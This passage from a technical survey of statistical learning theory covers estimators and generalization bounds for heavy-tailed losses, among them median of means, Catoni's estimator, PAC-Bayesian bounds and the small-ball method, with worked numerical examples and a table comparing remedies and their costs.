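With only a finite variance, the plain average can miss the risk by σ/√(nδ), where σ now denotes the standard deviation. The median-of-means estimator splits the n losses into k blocks of m = n/k, averages each block, and returns the median of the k averages. In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) give a short proof that this estimator's error bound depends on 1/δ only through a logarithm.

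Each block average has standard deviation σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses the risk by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do. The blocks are independent, and whether a block misses is a variable that equals 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the fraction of misses:

P( at least k/2 blocks miss ) ≤ exp( −2k(1/4)² ) = exp(−k/8).

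Choosing k = 8 ln(1/δ) makes the right-hand side δ, and 2σ/√m becomes

σ √( 32 ln(1/δ) / n ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the rule gives 111 blocks of nine losses each, with a margin of 0.67σ. Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 32σ for the plain average. The proof again uses bounded variables, but these are now indicators of whether each block fails, which are bounded whatever the losses are.

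*Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) uses fewer, larger blocks. Fourteen blocks of 71 losses give an error bound of 0.65σ at the same n and δ. Each block's mean is then off by 2e standard errors or more with probability at most 1/(4e²), and there are at most 2¹⁴ possible sets of blocks whose means are off by that much.

The median-of-means estimator also helps a learner choose among many hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and losses with standard deviation 1, a union bound on plain averages gave a margin of 141. Taking the median of 135 block averages for each hypothesis, with seven losses per block, gives a margin of 0.76 that holds for all the hypotheses at once.

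The median of means has a smaller margin than Chebyshev's inequality gives for the plain average only when δ is below about 0.6%. At δ = 5%, its margin is 0.31σ, compared with 0.14σ for the plain average. The median of means also discards information from rare losses. In the rare-failure example, the estimate stays at zero unless at least 56 of the 111 blocks contain a failure. The margin in that example is 211, so the guarantee allows an estimate of 0 when the true risk is 1.

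### Catoni's estimator

The plain average is the number y for which the deviations Xᵢ − y sum to zero. Catoni solves a modified equation,

ψ(α(X₁ − y)) + … + ψ(α(Xₙ − y)) = 0,

where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). For small x, ψ(x) is close to x, so typical losses count in full. A large x counts only through its logarithm. With n = 1,000, δ = 10⁻⁶ and the recommended α, a loss 1,000σ from y has the effect of one about 57σ away.

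The logarithm is there to rescue the moment generating function. Since exp(ψ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, the exponential of the transformed loss has a finite expected value whenever the variance is finite. The steps of Hoeffding's proof then go through. Markov's inequality shows that the left-hand side of the equation is probably negative at a point slightly above the risk and positive slightly below it, so the solution lies between them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

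σ √( 2t / (n − 2t) ), with t = ln(2/δ) as before.

| δ | Plain average, Chebyshev | Median of means | Catoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.086 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The table gives margins in standard deviations for n = 1,000. The margins for Catoni's estimator are almost the same as those of the general Hoeffding inequality for normal losses, and the constant √2 is the best possible. Because α depends on σ, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the variance to compute Catoni's estimate, whereas the median of means needs σ only for the margin.

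No estimator can do much better than these under a finite variance. Devroye and colleagues compare two populations in which a loss is nonzero with a small probability p, equal to c in one population and −c in the other. They choose p so that a sample of n zeros has probability 2δ. An estimator returns the same number for that sample in both populations, but the two means are 2pc apart, so it misses one of them by at least pc with probability at least δ. This error pc is at least σ√(ln(1/(2δ))/n), which is 0.11σ in the last row of the table.

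Li (2022) points out in *On Catoni's M-Estimation* that Catoni's inequality applies to one fixed function, and that an infinite class of hypotheses needs a separate uniform argument.

Lugosi and Mendelson also analyse a trimmed mean, which uses half the data to set a lower and an upper cut-off. It then averages the other half after moving any value outside the cut-offs to the nearer one. With 1,000 losses in total and δ = 10⁻⁶, their margin is 1.6σ, but the trimmed mean tolerates some deliberately corrupted data.

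### One estimator for every confidence level

The number of blocks and Catoni's α both depend on δ, so an evaluator who wants 95% and 99.9999% limits from the same data gets two different estimates. Devroye and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if only a finite variance is assumed, because no single estimator then has an error of at most a constant times σ√(ln(2/δ)/n) for every δ, even over a modest range.

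Suppose each of n losses follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/n, so that the sample total has mean 1 and the standard error of the average is 1/n. In a second population, the mean is c/n for some large c. If the total is c, the sample has the same distribution in both populations. Such a total is typical in the second population, so an accurate estimator must give a value near c/n for most of these samples. In the first population, that value is too high by about c standard errors. A total of c occurs there with probability 1/(e·c!), roughly exp(−c ln c), but sub-Gaussian accuracy allows an error this large only with probability of order exp(−c²), up to a constant in the exponent. For large c, no single estimator can therefore meet both requirements.

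No such estimator exists even for losses of 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for these losses because its margin uses the fixed number 1/2 instead of each distribution's own σ.

With some extra knowledge about the distribution, a single estimator can work down to exponentially small δ. Devroye and colleagues construct one for the case where the evaluator knows the variance up to a constant factor. Symmetry of the distribution or a limit on its kurtosis also suffices. They compute confidence intervals for δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, drop the shortest ones until all the remaining intervals overlap, and return the midpoint of the overlap.

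A bounded third moment lets the median of means use a number of blocks that doesn't depend on δ. Lugosi and Mendelson quote a bound of this kind by Minsker and Strawn. For a million losses with standard deviation 1 and third absolute central moment 5, a thousand blocks give a single estimate whose guarantee holds for every δ down to about 10⁻²⁵. At δ = 10⁻⁶, its margin is 0.016.

An evaluator who knows σ can also fix α at √(2/n)/σ in Catoni's estimator and accept a slightly heavier tail. With n = 1,000, the same estimate then has a margin of 0.11σ at a failure probability of 5% and 0.35σ at one in a million.

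### Accepting a slower rate

All these margins are infinite if the variance is. Suppose instead that a non-negative loss has a finite moment m = E[L^p] for some p between 1 and 2. Clipping still works, with different exponents. The bias is at most m/B^(p−1), and the variance of the clipped loss is at most mB^(2−p). With B = (mn/t)^(1/p), all three terms of the Bernstein bound have the same order, and the total is at most

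3.1 · m^(1/p) · (t/n)^((p−1)/p).

The error bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) at p = 2 and as n^(−1/3) at p = 1.5. For m = 1, a million data points and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error at p = 1.5 is at most 0.075. Halving the bound takes eight times as much data at p = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much at p = 1.1. Devroye and colleagues show that no estimator improves on these rates for all distributions with a given moment of order p. The median of means achieves them up to a constant, and *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) extends Catoni's estimator to the same range of p.

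Bounding the risk from above does not require a new estimator. *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) proves generalization bounds of order n^(−ε/(1+ε)) for losses with a bounded moment of order 1 + ε. This is the rate above with p = 1 + ε. The bounds include uniform, information-theoretic and PAC-Bayesian versions, and Aminian applies them to noisy iterative training.

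*A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* contains a short route to the underlying inequality. For u ≥ 0 and p between 1 and 2,

exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p.

The two sides agree at u = 0, and the right side minus the left has slope u^(p−1) − 1 + exp(−u). That slope is never negative, because u^(p−1) is at least u for u up to 1, where exp(−u) ≥ 1 − u, and at least 1 beyond. Setting u = λL and taking expected values gives

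E[exp(λ(R − L))] ≤ exp( λ^p m/p ),

where R is the risk. This is a one-sided substitute for Hoeffding's lemma. Multiplying n such factors and choosing the best λ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk − empirical risk ≤ m^(1/p) · ( (p/(p−1)) · ln(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p).

In the case just considered, this is 0.035. A single huge loss can still raise the plain average arbitrarily far above the risk, so the resulting upper limit is valid but sometimes very loose.

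Bounds that use information measures shrink more slowly as n grows, in the same way. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replace √(I/n) in the mutual-information bound on the expected gap with (I/n)^((p−1)/p). *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) obtains the same exponent for n with a different measure of dependence, and needs only the centred p-th moment of each hypothesis's loss. The exponent falls to zero at p = 1, where the bound no longer improves with n.

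### PAC-Bayesian bounds for heavy tails

A PAC-Bayesian bound is a randomized learner's average empirical risk plus a penalty for the distance between the learner's distribution P and a reference distribution Q.

The general inequality in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* has the penalty

( KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ ) / λ,

where Ψ is the logarithm of the MGF of the gap at λ, averaged over Q and the data. For sub-Gaussian losses Ψ is at most λ²σ²/(2n). For non-negative losses with second moment at most v, the one-sided inequality at p = 2 gives λ²v/(2n), which has the same form with v in place of σ². The argument therefore needs only second moments and keeps the logarithm of 1/δ. As before, the learner has to fix λ in advance or pay for a grid of values.

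This is consistent with the language-model example, in which a policy close to its starting point in KL divergence earned an enormous average reward. A small divergence can still let the average of heavy-tailed values rise a lot, but here it only has to keep the average of non-negative losses from falling far, which it can do because the losses are bounded below.

Without a one-sided argument the cost is higher. Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, reviews a bound by Alquier and Guedj that covers losses with a finite variance V, where the penalty is

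√( (V/(nδ)) · E_Q[(P/Q)²] ).

Suppose V = 1, n = 10,000 and P spreads evenly over 1% of Q, so the expected value is 100. The penalty is then 0.45 at δ = 0.05 and 100 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If the second moment is also at most 1, the one-sided bound with the best λ gives 0.039 and 0.061 at the same two values of δ.

Holland restores the logarithmic dependence on the confidence level by changing the risk estimate. He divides each loss by a scale s, applies a function that is nearly linear for small values and constant beyond ±√2, averages the results, and multiplies by s. Unlike Catoni's estimate, this one has a closed formula. Its error depends on the second moment instead of the variance, so adding a large constant to every loss increases the error, although subtracting a preliminary estimate of the mean reduces this effect. The resulting PAC-Bayesian bound assumes that the first three moments of the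 loss are finite. It also contains a term that depends on the posterior Q and may grow with the sample size n, which Holland says could slow convergence or even prevent consistency.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, truncate the loss inside the proof. Their rate improves from 1/√n for losses with a finite second moment towards 1/n as the order of the finite moment grows. The bounds faster than 1/√n compare the risk with the empirical risk times a factor slightly above 1, because the plain difference between the two fluctuates on the scale of 1/√n even for coin tosses.

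### The small-ball method

A learner who wants a good hypothesis may not need to know its risk. Suppose the learner minimizes the average squared error over a convex class, and let f* be the best predictor in the class. For any other predictor f, the squared error of f minus that of f* on one data point (X, Y) is

(f(X) − f*(X))² + 2ξ·(f(X) − f*(X)), where ξ = f*(X) − Y.

The learner's choice has an average difference of at most zero, since f* was also available. If the average difference is positive for every f farther than r from f*, the choice must lie within r of f*. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on the average of the first term and some control of the noise term, but no upper bound on the first term.

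*Learning without Concentration* (Mendelson, 2014) shows how upper and lower bounds on a sample average differ. Let |Z| equal 2√n with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. For n = 1,000, the expected value of Z² is 1.004. About one in a thousand samples of size n contains a value of |Z| near 63, which raises the average of Z² to about 5. But the average is never below 1, so it is always at least half the expected value.

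The small-ball condition turns this into a method. It requires constants κ and β such that, for any two predictors f and h in the class,

P( |f(X) − h(X)| ≥ κ‖f − h‖ ) ≥ β,

where ‖f − h‖ is the root mean square of the difference. By Hoeffding's inequality applied to the event in brackets, at least βn/2 data points satisfy it with probability at least 1 − exp(−β²n/2). On those samples the average squared difference is at least βκ²/2 times its expected value. For linear predictors with normal inputs and κ = 1/2, β is 0.62. If each difference merely has a fourth moment of at most ten times its squared second moment, β = 0.056 is valid.

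Mendelson extends the lower bound to all predictors at once and concludes that the distance between the learner's choice and f* is at most twice the larger of two distances. The first measures how far apart two predictors can be while agreeing on the sample, and depends only on the class and the inputs. The second measures how strongly the class can correlate with the noise ξ, and shrinks as the noise does.

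Mendelson's bound improves even on some bounds for bounded losses. One example is linear predictors of 100 random signs, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 10, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a million data points. Leaving out constants, the older bound on the squared distance is 0.01 and Mendelson's is 10⁻⁶, because the older bound does not shrink with the noise.

The constants are large, however. Saumard (2016), in *On optimality of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, quotes a version for least squares in D dimensions. If the noise is independent of the inputs and has variance σ², the squared distance is at most

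( 16/(βκ²) )² · σ²Dx/n

with probability at least 1 − exp(−β²n/4) − 1/x. With normal inputs, no choice of κ brings the leading constant below about 2,300, and the theorem requires hundreds of thousands of data points per dimension. The term 1/x also means that the bound depends on the confidence parameter polynomially, because noise with only a finite variance can still produce one extreme label.

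The condition fails when two predictors can differ greatly on a rare set of inputs and agree elsewhere. Saumard's simplest example is a histogram, which predicts a constant in each of D equally likely cells. Two histograms can differ in only one cell, so β is at most 1/D. The bound is then of order D³/n, while the true error of least squares with bounded noise is of order D/n. For D = 100, the bound requires 10,000 times as much data as least squares needs. The same happens with wavelets, and for trigonometric functions the bound is at best of order D^(5/2)/n. For those functions and noise with finite variance, Saumard recovers the correct rate by assuming that the target is smooth and applying the condition only in some directions.

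*Extending the small-ball method* (Mendelson, 2017) removes the requirement that a single pair of constants work for the whole class. Its new lower bound also holds under a majority vote over blocks of data, so learners can combine it with medians of means. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) treats convex losses other than squared error. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) uses a different condition, which excludes predictors that are much worse than f* but only with tiny probability. It gives a regression example that satisfies this condition but violates the small-ball condition.

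The method bounds the chosen predictor's distance from the best predictor in the class, but not the generalization gap. An evaluator who has to report the chosen predictor's risk therefore still needs fresh data and one of the other remedies.

### Remedies and their prices

| Failed assumption | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is unbounded, with second moment at most v | Clip at B and use Bernstein's inequality | Bias up to v/(4B), and little information about losses above B |
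| Only the variance is finite, and δ is small | Median of means | A separate estimate for each δ, and a margin about four times the sub-Gaussian one |
| The same, with a known limit on the variance | Catoni's estimator | A separate estimate for each δ, which depends on that limit |
| The variance is infinite, but a moment of order p between 1 and 2 is finite | Clipping or median of means | Rate n^(−(p−1)/p) |
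| Large losses are possible, but only an upper limit on the risk is needed | The plain average with the one-sided inequality | Non-negative losses with a known moment bound, and a loose limit after a huge loss |
| The losses are dependent, with only marginal tail conditions | Prove the tail condition given every history | Harder to verify, and without it the exponent can fall from order n to √n |
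| The statistic is convex and Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, with sub-Gaussian inputs | The version of Talagrand's theorem for unbounded inputs | A factor of up to ln n in the exponent |
| The algorithm is stable, but the loss is unbounded | Moment conditions on how the loss changes | A polynomial term in 1/δ |
| The learner's distribution depends on the data, and the losses are heavy-tailed | A one-sided PAC-Bayesian bound, or a truncated risk estimate | Non-negative losses with a moment bound, or extra terms that depend on Q |
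| No two-sided bound holds over the class | The small-ball method | A bound on the distance to the best predictor only, with large constants, and poor results for localized functions |
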